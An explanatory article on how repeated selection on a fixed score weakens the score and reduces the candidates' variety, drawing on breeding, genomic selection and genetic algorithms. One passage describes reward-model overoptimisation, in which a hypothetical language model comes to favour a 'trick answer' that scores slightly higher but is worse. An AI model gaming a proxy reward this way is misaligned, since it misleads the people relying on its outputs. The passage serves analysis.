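# Repeated selection on a fixed score: how the score loses its meaning and the candidates lose their variety

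## What selecting on a score does to the score and to the candidates

Repeated selection on a fixed score is a way to look for something good when nobody knows how to make it directly. The selector produces a batch of candidates, scores each one by a rule that does not change, keeps the best and builds the next batch from those. Plant and animal breeders work this way, as do programmers who run genetic algorithms, which imitate breeding in a computer, and companies that train language models on rewards.

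Repeated selection on a fixed score often makes the score a worse guide to the quality it stands for. It also makes the candidates more alike, until the selector has little left to choose between. Both effects can occur without anyone cheating, because much of each follows from arithmetic. Small invented examples show this more clearly than real cases do.

### The terms, at a medical school

A medical school wants students who will do well in medicine. This true quality is its target. Nobody can measure it at admission, so the school ranks applicants by their test marks, which are the score, or proxy. The score is fixed as long as the school keeps the same marking rule each time it selects.

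An applicant's mark can be wrong in two ways. One is fresh noise, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep, which changes at every sitting. The other is repeatable error, such as a knack for multiple-choice papers that has nothing to do with medicine, which raises the applicant's mark every time. Where candidates have copies or descendants, as in breeding or program search, those inherit the repeatable error but not the noise. Re-testing separates the two, because the noise averages out over repeated sittings and the repeatable error remains. *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests* notes that people with extreme marks tend to get less extreme ones on a re-test, because no test is perfectly reliable.

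Selection strength is how small a share of applicants the school admits. In methods with no cut-off, a higher score only makes a candidate more likely to survive, and strength is how steeply that chance increases with the score. Diversity is how many different kinds of candidate remain and how evenly the pool is divided among them. For a single quantity such as ability, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is a convenient measure of spread.

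### One round in numbers

Suppose the score is the target plus an independent error. The target and the error each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the selector keeps the 20% of candidates with the highest scores.

The variances add, so the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The top fifth of a bell curve lies on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the survivors' average score at 1.98. Target and error contribute equally to the score, so the survivors' average target and average error are both 0.99. Selection has therefore raised the average target by about one standard deviation, but the score overstates this gain by a factor of two.

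Selection also reduces the spread. Breeders write the fraction by which the score's variance falls as k = i(i − x), where i is the survivors' average score and x the cut-off, both in standard deviations. Here i is 1.40 and x is 0.84, so k is 0.78 and the score's variance drops from 2 to 0.44. *Response to genomic selection* (Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma, 2012) uses the same formula for livestock and puts k usually between 0.7 and 0.9. The target's variance falls less because half of it is unrelated to the score and selection doesn't change that half. The other half shrinks by 78%, which leaves 61% of the target's original variance.

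| | Everyone | Top 20% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1.98 | 3.77 |
| Average target | 0 | 0.99 | 1.88 |
| Variance of target | 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of score with target | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the correlation between score and target falls from 0.71 among all candidates to 0.42 among the survivors, even though no candidate gamed the score and the scoring rule did not change. This happens because a candidate with a modest target value could pass the cut-off only with a large error in its favor, while a candidate with an excellent target value could pass without one. Target and error were unrelated in the full pool, but they correlate at −0.64 among the survivors.

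*Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* (Jaehn, Hissbach and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among real applicants to German medical schools, which weigh school grades together with an admission test. Among everyone who took the tests, better grades went with better test results (a correlation of 0.28). Among those who enrolled, the correlation was about 0.10 for one test and 0.08 for the other, because a strong result on one criterion had made up for a weak result on the other. The loss of predictive power was smaller than in the invented example. For the more widely used test, the correlation with marks in the first two years of medical school was 0.18 among enrolled students, compared with an estimated 0.23 among all applicants.

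A score can have a low correlation among survivors and still have been a good one to select on. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it the "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people it has already let in. The score in the example above worked, but it is less informative in the next round, when the selector must rank the survivors or candidates who resemble them.

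How much selection weakens the score as a measure of the target depends on the kind of error. If the error is fresh noise each time, scoring the survivors again lowers their average score from 1.98 to 0.99, which is their true average on the target. The new score correlates with the target at 0.62, below the original 0.71 because the survivors' target values vary less than those of the full pool. If the error is repeatable, scoring them again gives the same inflated average of 1.98 and the same correlation of 0.42.

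New variation can limit the damage. In a breeding population, the shuffling of parental genes restores part of the lost variation in each generation, so the decline levels off. In an example from Van Grevenhof and colleagues, breeders keep 5% of the animals, and the correlation between predicted and true genetic merit falls from 0.80 before settling at 0.70.

### What many rounds add

Now suppose that new variation fully restores the spread after every round. If the error is fresh noise each round, the target rises by about 1 per round and the score overstates it by about 1, however long selection continues. If descendants inherit the error, the target still rises by about 1 per round, but so does the error. After ten rounds the score is about 20 and the target about 10, so halving the score would still give a roughly correct estimate of the target.

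Selection does harm only if whatever raises the score stops helping the target or begins to hurt it. Let the score be u + w, and let the target be u − 0.02w². u is useful but cannot exceed 10, just as a crop cannot put more than all of its growth into grain. w has no limit and only does harm, which is tiny at first and grows with the square of w. Each round of selection adds 1 to both u and w until u reaches 10.

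| Rounds | u | w | Score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 15 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 2 |
| 25 | 10 | 25 | 35 | −2.5 |

Anyone who checked the score against the target during the first ten rounds would find nearly perfect agreement and might reasonably stop checking. The penalty is 0.02 at w = 1, too small to notice in most measurements, but it reaches 8 at w = 20. After round ten, only w can still raise the score, so all further selection increases the harmful part. Someone who watches only the score would see its gains slow from two points a round to one, but would never see it fall.

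Overoptimisation is selecting on a score beyond the point where the target stops rising or begins to fall. Developers of language models have seen the same rise and fall with reward models, which are trained to approximate human judgement.

In the example, the damage comes from carrying on too long, and stopping at round ten would have achieved a target value of 8. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result, which it calls "Goldilocks' law". However little information the designer gives about the true goal, there is some imperfect score that improves on the status quo if the optimiser is weak enough, even where a sufficiently capable optimiser would cause a catastrophe. The theorem shows only that such a score exists, so it offers little help in deciding when to stop selecting on a particular score.

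### Three ways a score fails

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government tries to use them for control. "Goodhart's law" has since become a label for almost any measure that becomes unreliable when people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. For selection on a score, these can be grouped into three, because two of them involve someone altering the link between the score and the target.

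In the one-round calculation, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model this effect the same way, with the score equal to the goal plus a normally distributed error. They call it "regressional" and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The selected candidates' scores overstate how well they meet the goal, but in this model a higher cut-off always raises their average on the goal.

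That reassuring property comes from the bell curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the outcome depends on the tails of the target and error distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. If extreme targets are more common than extreme errors, strong selection stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, a very high score mostly reflects a very large error, and further selection gains nothing. In the worst case, the average target falls as the cut-off rises. Two scores with the same overall correlation can therefore perform quite differently at the top, and a correlation measured on ordinary candidates does not reveal the difference.

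A score can fail at extreme values, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "extremal" failure, in two ways. First, the score may rest on a simplification that holds in the range where people observed it. Their example is a curve that looks straight because its higher-order terms are small in that range; selection then moves to where those terms are large. Second, the relation between the score and what it is meant to measure may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds its makers designed it for. The example with u and w contains both. The term 0.02w² is negligible early and decisive later, and once u reaches its ceiling, the score's gains come from a different source. Averaging over repeated scorings would not help, because w is present in every scoring.

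The remaining failure occurs when candidates, or people acting on them, change what the score responds to. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) retell a case from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid one cent for every rat's tail to reduce the number of rats. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty. Before the bounty, a delivered tail was decent evidence of one rat fewer, but paying for tails destroyed that connection.

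Manheim and Garrabrant divide such cases by who breaks the link between the score and the goal. In their "causal" category, the selector breaks it, as when a teacher raises grades without improving learning. In their "adversarial" category, other parties with their own aims break it. In their simplest model of an adversary, the selector's score is the goal plus some other factor X. Another party knows this and fills the pool with candidates in which a high X goes together with what that party wants. By picking high scorers, the selector also picks high X and unknowingly serves the other party's aim.

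The distinction between extreme values and altered links is less sharp for cattle and computer programs, which have no aims. John and colleagues argue that intention makes no difference to the outcome. Random mutation will sooner or later produce whatever raises the score most easily, and selection will keep it.

### A formula common to evolution and reinforcement learning

A sharp cut-off is only one way to select. Many methods instead change each candidate's share of the pool in proportion to its score. Suppose that in each round every candidate x has its share multiplied by exp(β·r(x)), where r(x) is the score and β sets the selection strength, and that all shares then shrink or grow together so that they add up to one. The exponents add from round to round. After t rounds,

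pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(βt · r(x))

where p₀(x) is the share at the start and ∝ means "is proportional to". Strength and time enter only as the product βt, so twenty gentle rounds have the same effect as ten rounds twice as strong.

Evolutionary theorists derive this formula from the replicator equation, their basic model of natural selection in a large population without mutation. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) writes the equation in terms of the logarithm of a type's share, which grows at a rate equal to the type's fitness minus the population's average fitness. When fitness is a fixed score, adding up that growth over time gives the formula above. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that Bayes's rule for revising beliefs has the same form, with hypotheses in place of organisms.

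In reinforcement learning, the shares are the probabilities that a policy (for a language model, the model itself) gives to each possible output. Training raises the probability of outputs that earn more reward than average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats a population share and a policy's probability as "the same number in both readings", and describes the replicator equation as the limit of certain learning rules as their steps shrink towards zero. This correspondence justifies comparing a herd of cattle with a language model.

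*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model that can give three answers to a question. A good answer has true quality 0.9 and score 0.62. A middling one has quality 0.6 and score 0.48. A trick answer has quality of only 0.4 but the highest score, 0.64. The model starts out giving the trick answer 2% of the time and each of the other two 49% of the time. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following.

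| βt | Good answer | Middling answer | Trick answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.639 | 0.429 |

Early on, selection mostly removes the middling answer, and quality improves. Then only the good answer and the trick are left, and the trick's score advantage of 0.02, which has little visible effect at first, compounds until the trick dominates. The average score rises throughout, but about three quarters of the rise comes before βt = 30, and the score gains only 0.02 during the later decline in quality.

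The formula also settles something about diversity. Divide the expression for one candidate by the expression for another:

pₜ(x)/pₜ(y) = p₀(x)/p₀(y) · exp(βt · (r(x) − r(y)))

If x and y have equal scores, the exponent is zero and their ratio never changes. Exponential reweighting removes low scorers, and much of the variety with them, but it leaves candidates that tie for the top in their original proportions. A hundred different programs that pass every test would all survive, however strong the selection. If a search ends up with only one of them, something besides the score must have removed the others.

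One such cause is chance in a finite pool, an effect biologists call genetic drift. If the next hundred candidates are drawn at random from a hundred equally good ones, with repeats allowed, each original has a 37% chance of leaving no copy. On average, over a third of the variety is lost in one round, even though the score played no part. After enough rounds, all the candidates descend from a single original.

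The learning rule can also reduce variety. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a mixture of several policies trained by ordinary gradient ascent, the standard way of adjusting a model in small steps towards higher reward. The resulting equation resembles the replicator equation, but has an extra factor that multiplies each policy's advantage over the average by its current weight. If two above-average policies are equally good, the more common one therefore gets a stronger push and pulls further ahead. Natural gradient ascent, a modified method, removes the extra factor and recovers the replicator equation exactly. The amount of variety lost can therefore depend on the choice of training method, even when the reward is the same.

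### Two general claims

John and colleagues make the broadest claim about the score. They argue that rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that makes it a worse approximation of the goal, provided two conditions hold. The proxy must have consequences for the candidates, and the system must be complex enough to allow ways of raising the proxy that do not equally serve the goal. Both conditions hold in the example with u and w, where w is one such way.

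John and colleagues apply their claim widely, but they write that pressure on a proxy does not guarantee that it will fail. Some signals cannot drift far from the goal because the goal causes them. Some proxies inflate but stay informative, as when all the scores rise together. The selector may also face selection. A company that rewards its sales staff for the wrong thing can go bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to check what they reward. In their reply to commentators, John and colleagues also distinguish between a proxy that was poor from the start and one that gets worse because people optimise it. Relying more heavily on the first may still help, while relying more heavily on the second tends to make the problem worse.

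With so many exceptions, the claim may fit any result. John and colleagues admit that their link between complexity and failure "remains to be rigorously tested", and that it is unclear what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious about the same mechanisms. It says they do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always lowers the target, and that a proxy needs checking under the selection it will guide. The useful questions are then how fast the link between score and target weakens as selection gets stronger, and whether the target falls or only rises more slowly than the score.

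Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on the paper, that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits the harm. They also want the agents to spend periods apart, so that each can develop before mixing with the rest. Their evidence is a set of examples. Groups of people solve problems better when members first work alone and then combine their solutions. In a population of programs that play rock-paper-scissors against one another, if every program always plays rock, the first mutant that always plays paper beats them. Such a population can cycle through strategies without improving, whereas a varied one forces its members to find new strategies.

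The game is weaker support than it looks, at least for selection on a fixed score, because each player's score depends on who else is in the pool. A fixed score remains u + w no matter how varied the candidates are. The commentary also moves between two kinds of diversity, many different candidates and many different proxies, which need not have the same effect.

John and colleagues accept in their reply that a selector who ranks candidates consistently by several proxies has in effect combined them into one, which can also fail. Still, the proxies' weaknesses may partly cancel out, so using several can lower the risk or slow the decline without removing the problem. They are more interested in proxies that contradict each other and never merge into a single ranking.

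Under a single fixed score, the reason to keep a varied pool of candidates is that it preserves alternatives. If the selector in the u and w example had set aside some candidates from round ten, it would still have candidates with a target value of 8 when the leaders had fallen to 2. But the score would rank those older candidates last, at 20 against 30, so the selector would need to measure the target directly to know that it should return to them.

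## Breeding plants and animals by a genetic prediction

Many breeders now rank young animals and plants by a prediction computed from their DNA, a method called genomic selection. Researchers have measured how these predictions lose accuracy from generation to generation. Breeding companies keep pedigrees and measurements for many years, so they can check an old prediction against later evidence about the same animals. In computer simulations, researchers know every candidate's true genetic merit and can compare it directly with the score.

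### A score computed from DNA

A company that breeds laying hens wants parents whose daughters will lay well. Cocks lay no eggs and hens need about a year to show how well they lay, so the company has to wait for the hens' records and judge the cocks by their female relatives.

Genomic selection shortens the wait. The company first assembles a training population of birds with known egg records and tests their DNA at thousands of markers, which are positions where the DNA differs from bird to bird. At each marker, a bird carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. The company then fits a model of the form

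trait = average + Σ (copies of the variant at marker j) × (effect of marker j) + remainder

and adds up the estimated effects for each new chick. The sum is the chick's predicted breeding value, and it requires only a DNA sample. When Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, tried this on a commercial line of brown-egg hens, a generation took 28 weeks, half the usual time.

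The target is the true breeding value, which is what a bird's genes contribute to its offspring. The score is the predicted breeding value, and breeders call its correlation with the true value the accuracy. The score stays fixed until someone refits the model.

Most markers have no effect on egg laying. They are useful because a marker close to a causal gene on the chromosome usually passes to the offspring with it, so a particular marker variant tends to accompany a particular variant of the gene. Geneticists call this association linkage disequilibrium. If the model overestimates the value of a marker variant, the error recurs in the score of every bird that inherits the variant.

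### Why the prediction gets worse

The association between marker and gene weakens even without selection. Each parent shuffles its two copies of a chromosome before passing one on, and this process, called recombination, sometimes separates a marker from the gene beside it. If that happens in a share c of transmissions, the association under random mating is multiplied by 1 − c each generation. After ten generations, 90% of it remains if c is 1%, and 35% if c is 10%.

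Selection further reduces the prediction's accuracy by changing how common each variant is. Once every candidate carries the same variant of a marker, that marker can no longer distinguish between them, even if a nearby gene still varies. The nearest marker that still varies is then farther from the gene, so recombination separates the two more often. Some genes also change the effects of others, so an effect estimated in the old population may not hold after selection has changed which variants are common.

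Selection also uses up the genetic differences that the model predicts well, so the loss of correlation in the one-round calculation recurs over many generations. Part of the original accuracy came from family relationships, since close relatives share many markers, and that part fades as the candidates become less closely related to the training population.

In 2007 the geneticist W. M. Muir compared selection with random mating in a simulation. *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection* (Jannink, 2010) reports that in this simulation the genetic predictions lost accuracy much faster when they were used to choose parents than when the population mated at random. Time therefore explains only part of the decline.

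Other simulations also suggest that accuracy falls faster under selection. *Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values in future* (Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues, 2021) cites an early simulation without selection, in which accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations. When Wolc and colleagues simulated hens and used the predictions to choose the parents, accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.34 over eight generations if the model was not refitted. The hens' genetic gain kept up with the forecast for about three generations and then fell behind. These two simulations differ in other ways too, so Muir's direct comparison is better evidence.

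### The decline in commercial pigs

Nobody knows a real pig's true breeding value, so field studies must estimate the accuracy of predictions indirectly. Hollifield and colleagues used records from a commercial population of pigs born between 2008 and 2020. For a growth trait and a fitness trait related to the number of offspring, they trained a model on only the earlier generations, predicted the later ones, and compared these predictions with those from a model that had all the records.

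| | Growth | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Records | over 160,000 | under 28,000 |
| Accuracy in the first generation after training | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Average fall by generation nine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Fall as a share of the starting accuracy | 19% | 41% |

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Generation nine, the ninth in the herd's records, came at most five generations after the training data ended, so these losses built up quickly. Some falls were steeper than the averages. When the training data stopped at generation four, accuracy for fitness dropped from 0.46 in generation five to 0.22 in generation nine.

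The predictions also increasingly exaggerated the differences between pigs. With training data up to generation four, a predicted fitness difference of one unit between two pigs in generation five corresponded to a difference of 0.63 units when estimated from the full data. In generation nine, it corresponded to only 0.21 units. For growth, the figure fell from 0.84 to 0.66.

The decline cannot all be attributed to selection. The company had selected heavily for growth and only indirectly for fitness, yet the predictions for growth lasted better. Hollifield and colleagues attribute this to growth's higher heritability and much larger number of records. They also reconstructed their restricted models later, so the company had not used these scores to choose parents. The pig study shows how fast an old prediction loses accuracy in a working herd, whereas Muir's simulation isolates the effect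 of selection.

Field evidence also suggests that selection uses up variation. Hidalgo (2021) found that heritability in a pig population fell over ten years by about 50% for growth traits and about 25% for fitness traits. Existing genetic conflicts between growth and fitness also became stronger. In such a herd, selecting on growth alone reduces fitness by increasing amounts, and the growth score does not include this loss.

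### A plateau in simulated barley

Jannink's own simulation tracked gain and diversity for longer. It started with real marker data from 192 barley lines in a University of Minnesota breeding programme. Jannink randomly chose 100 markers to serve as the causal genes and excluded them from the prediction model, which used the rest. In each cycle, the 20 best of 200 candidates became the parents of the next 200. Conventional breeding, in which breeders measure the plants before choosing among them, took two seasons per cycle. Genomic selection took one, so 20 seasons allowed 10 conventional cycles or 19 genomic ones.

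Genomic selection gained faster than conventional selection at first, but after about 12 cycles it gained almost nothing. This happened with training populations of 200 and 1,000, and with heritabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. By the end of the 20 seasons, conventional selection was making faster progress.

Jannink regularly refitted the model with new field measurements, so an outdated model cannot be the whole explanation. The most immediate cause was the loss of genetic variance. Genomic selection generally produced more inbreeding per cycle than conventional selection, and it went through twice as many cycles in the same time. Many favourable gene variants disappeared from the population, and selection could not have recovered them even with perfect predictions.

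A poor score may speed up the loss of variety. In Jannink's simulation, inbreeding was lower in the seasons when the model had just received new data and higher in the seasons between. Jannink's explanation is that a less accurate model relies more on family averages, so close relatives get similar scores and are selected together. In the hen simulation, however, inbreeding rose faster with refitting (0.89% per generation) than without it (about 0.69%), excluding the first two generations. Wolc and colleagues suggest that fresh data from close relatives also makes a model favour whole families. The effect of refitting on diversity thus seems to depend on the breeding scheme.

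Jannink modified the score to give extra weight to favourable marker variants that were still rare, so that selection would make them more common before chance removed them. This raised the final gain by 14% to 28%. Rare variants had larger effects in this simulation, which suits the method especially well, but the improvement was still 10% to 15% when Jannink drew the effects without regard to rarity.

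The extra weight reduced early gains surprisingly little. It made the score less accurate in the first cycle, since the score no longer ranked plants purely by their predicted merit. But a gene's contribution to the genetic variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of one of its two variants, so a gene whose favourable variant rises from 5% to 50% contributes about five times as much variance as before. The added variance increased the response to selection, and gains soon caught up.

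The simulation had no new mutations, and its causal genes were probably easier to track with markers than real ones are. Jannink therefore presents the results as a guide to what can go wrong and what might help, and warns against using them to forecast the gains of a real breeding programme.

### Robertson's limits

The trade-off between fast gain and lasting gain long predates DNA testing. Robertson (1960) worked out how far selection can go before a population runs out of useful variation. The central quantity is the effective population size, N, which is the number of parents in an idealised population that would lose variation by chance at the same rate as the real one.

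Suppose that a useful variant starts at frequency q, and that animals with two copies have a reproductive advantage s over animals with none. If each copy adds half of the advantage, the chance that the variant eventually spreads to the whole population is

(1 − e^(−2Nsq)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

For a given starting frequency, this chance depends only on the product of N and s. A variant that starts at 10% with an advantage s of 0.05 has a 63% chance of spreading to the whole population if N is 100. If N is 20, its chance is only 21%, not much higher than the 10% for a variant with no advantage.

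Robertson also derived a simple limit for the total gain. When selection on each gene is weak compared with chance, the genetic variance shrinks by about 1/(2N) per generation, and the gain per generation shrinks with it. If the first generation gains R, the total is

R + R(1 − 1/2N) + R(1 − 1/2N)² + … = 2N × R

A population reaches half of this total within about 1.4N generations. With an effective size of 20, it can gain 40 times what it gained in the first generation, half of it within about 28 generations.

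When a breeder can test only a certain number of candidates, keeping fewer parents increases R but reduces N. The table applies the theory to 200 candidates, treating the number kept as N. R is proportional to i, the survivors' average score in standard deviations, so the limit is proportional to N × i.

| Candidates kept | Strength i | N × i | Half of the limit reached within |
|---|---|---|---|
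| 10 | 2.06 | 21 | 14 generations |
| 20 | 1.76 | 35 | 28 generations |
| 40 | 1.40 | 56 | 56 generations |
| 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 140 generations |

Keeping half of the candidates gives the highest limit on total gain. Hardly any breeder would choose this, because the first generation would gain less than half as much as with 20 parents, and the greater total could take centuries to reach. The best selection strength depends on how long the breeder plans to keep selecting.

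The 2N rule assumes that the effects of genes add up and that selection does not quickly spread useful variants to the whole population. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait* compares the theory with a range of real selection experiments. The gains over 50 generations, relative to the gain in the first, were just below Robertson's prediction, and allowing for new mutations changes that prediction little.

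Robertson's limit applies to a closed population, and many breeders bring in outside material. This may be one reason why the evidence from crops looks contradictory. In *Understanding crop genetic diversity under modern plant breeding*, Fu (2015) describes two maize populations under continuous selection that lost about 40% of their heterozygosity (how often an individual carries two different variants of the same gene) in 12 generations. Yet an analysis of 44 studies of crop varieties released by breeders found that diversity fell by 6% before the 1960s and then increased. Fu argues that many such studies pool varieties from several breeding programmes, which can hide the losses within each one.

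### When plain measurement wins

If an accurate score uses up variation quickly, a cruder one might produce more improvement in the long run. Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, tested this in a simulated livestock population over 50 generations. In each generation, the best fifth of the males and the best fifth of the females became parents. One version used phenotypic selection, which chooses the animals with the best measured trait and ignores DNA and pedigree. Two others used predictions from genomic models that were refitted every generation, one with the candidate's own measurement and one without it.

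When genes had simple additive effects, the initial accuracy was about 0.83 for genomic selection with the animals' own measurements, 0.70 without them and 0.62 for phenotypic selection. Genomic selection with own measurements also produced the fastest early progress. But after 50 generations, both genomic methods had used up more than 80% of the genetic variance, while phenotypic selection had used up about 60%. The number of causal genes that still varied had fallen by about 40% under genomic selection and by 20% under phenotypic selection.

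By the end of simulations by Wientjes and colleagues, phenotypic selection had outperformed genomic selection that didn't use the candidates' own measurements under all three genetic models. It outperformed genomic selection that did use them only when the simulation included epistasis, where the effect of one gene depends on others. Under epistasis, the genes' average effects changed so much that after 50 generations of genomic selection they correlated at only about 0.45 with the original ones. This made the measurements from earlier generations, which the prediction model relied on, less informative.

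These results compare the methods over equal numbers of generations. In practice, the main attraction of selecting candidates without measuring their own traits is that each generation takes less time. A breeder who fits two genomic generations into the time of one conventional generation sooner gets the early gains and runs out of variation. For species that reproduce slowly, 50 generations is far longer than most breeders plan for.

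### The price of choosing close relatives

Breeders can limit the loss of variation without giving up an accurate score. One method, optimum-contribution selection, decides how many matings each animal should get by maximising

average predicted merit of the offspring − penalty × average relatedness of the population

With a small penalty, the method concentrates matings on the highest-ranked animals even if they are close relatives, while a large penalty spreads matings across families. Henryon, Ostersen and colleagues (2015), in *Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised*, simulated a pig-like population under nine penalties. They used predictions based on pedigrees and measured traits, without DNA markers. A penalty of 50 gave the fastest progress in generations 23 to 25. The table compares two other penalties with it.

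| Penalty | Gain per unit of time, generations 6–8 | Inbreeding rate, generations 6–8 | Gain per unit of time, generations 23–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 5% higher | 564% higher | 38% lower |
| 5,000 | 84% lower | 92% lower | 66% lower |

Cutting the penalty from 50 to 5 thus added very little early gain, while inbreeding rose more than sixfold and progress in the later generations fell to 62% of what it would have been. The early benefit was so small because the highest-ranked candidates tend to be related to one another. Replacing some of them with slightly lower-ranked animals from other families sacrifices little merit and preserves much more variation. However, a population bred to avoid relatedness above almost everything else keeps its variation but makes little use of it.

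Few breeders used the method when Henryon and colleagues wrote, partly because breeders cannot always give each animal its ideal number of matings. The simulation suggests that they can get most of the benefit without doing so. Under most of the practical restrictions tested, such as optimising only the choice of males, the method kept 67% to 99% of its long-term advantage over selecting the top-ranked animals.

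Inbreeding in real flocks can also differ from what was planned. Wolc and colleagues split their hen line in two and designed a genomic and a conventional programme to have the same inbreeding per year. After three years, the genomic line was better on most of the 16 traits in the selection index and had improved twice as much on some of them. But its average inbreeding coefficient had reached 4.1%, compared with 2.7% in the conventional line. The genomic hens also laid more eggs, but 5.7% of their eggs were defective, compared with 4.0% in the conventional line.

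### Refitting the model, and what it cannot restore

The standard remedy for a prediction that loses accuracy over generations is to measure some of the recent candidates, add the results to the training data and refit the model. The score is then no longer fixed, as also happens when developers revise the evaluator during a search for better computer programs. In the simulated hens, accuracy after eight generations was 0.73 with refitting every generation and 0.34 without refitting.

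Refitting the model helps more when the markers are weakly associated with the causal genes. Viana, da Silva and Lopes (2025), in *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, simulated seven cycles of selection in broiler chickens. Never refitting the model reduced the total gain by 8.9% when these associations were strong at the outset and by 55% when they were weak. In the population with strong associations, updating the model with measurements from 10% of each generation instead of 20% reduced the gain by only 1.6%.

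*Optimizing self-pollinated crop breeding employing genomic selection* (Sabadin, DoVale and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation of rice breeding. When the training population was never updated and each cycle had 24 parents, the accuracy of the predictions was negative from about the eighth cycle, meaning that plants with higher predictions were on average worse. Sabadin and colleagues also tested several ways of updating the training population. Keeping only the last three generations worked about as well as keeping all the data. Adding at least 768 newly measured plants per cycle kept the accuracy satisfactory for eight to ten cycles, but it then declined steadily even under the best scheme.

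One reason for such a decline is that new measurements become less informative as the candidates become more alike. In the population of Wientjes and colleagues, heritability started at 0.40, so non-genetic variation was 1.5 times as large as genetic variation. If the genetic variance falls to a fifth of its original value while the rest stays the same, heritability drops to 0.2/(0.2 + 1.5), or about 0.12. The breeder then needs many more measurements to estimate the genes' effects as accurately. Refitting the model also cannot bring back a variant that the population has lost, which is why Jannink's barley stopped improving despite its updated model.

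Breeders can also measure the candidates themselves before making the final choice. Sabadin and colleagues compared two schemes for breeding rice. One selected young plants by DNA alone and took one year per cycle. The other added a selection step based on the measured trait and took two years per cycle. Both used predictions from the original training population. After ten years, the slower scheme had gained about 20% more.

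## How strongly a genetic algorithm should select

A genetic algorithm is a program that breeds candidate solutions to a problem. The candidates might be delivery routes, timetables or machine settings, each written as a string of symbols, and the programmer writes a function that scores any string. Because a generation takes seconds or less instead of months, researchers can repeat the same search at many selection strengths and compare the results. Weak selection makes slow progress, but strong selection can fill the population with copies of one candidate before the search has found a good solution, which programmers call premature convergence. The best strength is usually in between, but it varies a great deal from problem to problem.

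### From one generation to the next

In each generation, the algorithm scores all the candidates and picks parents, favouring those with high scores. Crossover then builds children from parts of two parents. For example, cutting 110010 and 001101 in the middle and swapping their second halves gives the children 110101 and 001010. Finally, mutation changes a few symbols at random, and the children replace their parents.

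One way to favour high scores is proportional selection, which makes a candidate's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its score. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, show that a candidate's share of the population after t generations is then proportional to its initial share times its score to the power t. The same exponential formula describes evolution and reinforcement learning, except that here the logarithm of the score replaces the score.

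The strength of proportional selection depends on how large the differences between scores are relative to the average score. In a population that averages 1, a candidate with a score of 2 gets, on average, twice as many copies as a candidate with a score of 1. If the programmer adds 100 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but the better candidate's advantage shrinks from 100% to about 1%. The advantage also shrinks during a run, as the population's average score approaches the best score.

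Tournament selection avoids both problems by using only the order of the scores. It draws s candidates at random, makes the best of them a parent and repeats this until it has enough parents. A larger s means stronger selection. Truncation selection keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates, as many breeders do.

### Takeover time

Goldberg and Deb also introduced takeover time as a way to compare the strength of these schemes. The population starts with a single copy of the best candidate, and selection runs without crossover or mutation. The takeover time is the expected number of generations until the population, in the words of the computer scientist Günter Rudolph, "consists entirely of copies of the best individual".

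For tournaments, the calculation is short. Let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best candidate. A tournament can produce another such parent only if all s of its entrants come from this share, so after one generation Q becomes Qˢ, and after t generations it is Q₀ raised to the power sᵗ. In a population of n, Q starts at 1 − 1/n. Solving for the time at which only one candidate in n is still different gives approximately

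takeover time = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For 1,000 candidates, takeover takes about 13 generations with tournaments of 2 and about 4 with tournaments of 10. Takeover time grows slowly with population size. With a million candidates and tournaments of 2, it is only about 24 generations, because the number of copies of the best candidate roughly doubles each generation until they make up a large part of the population.

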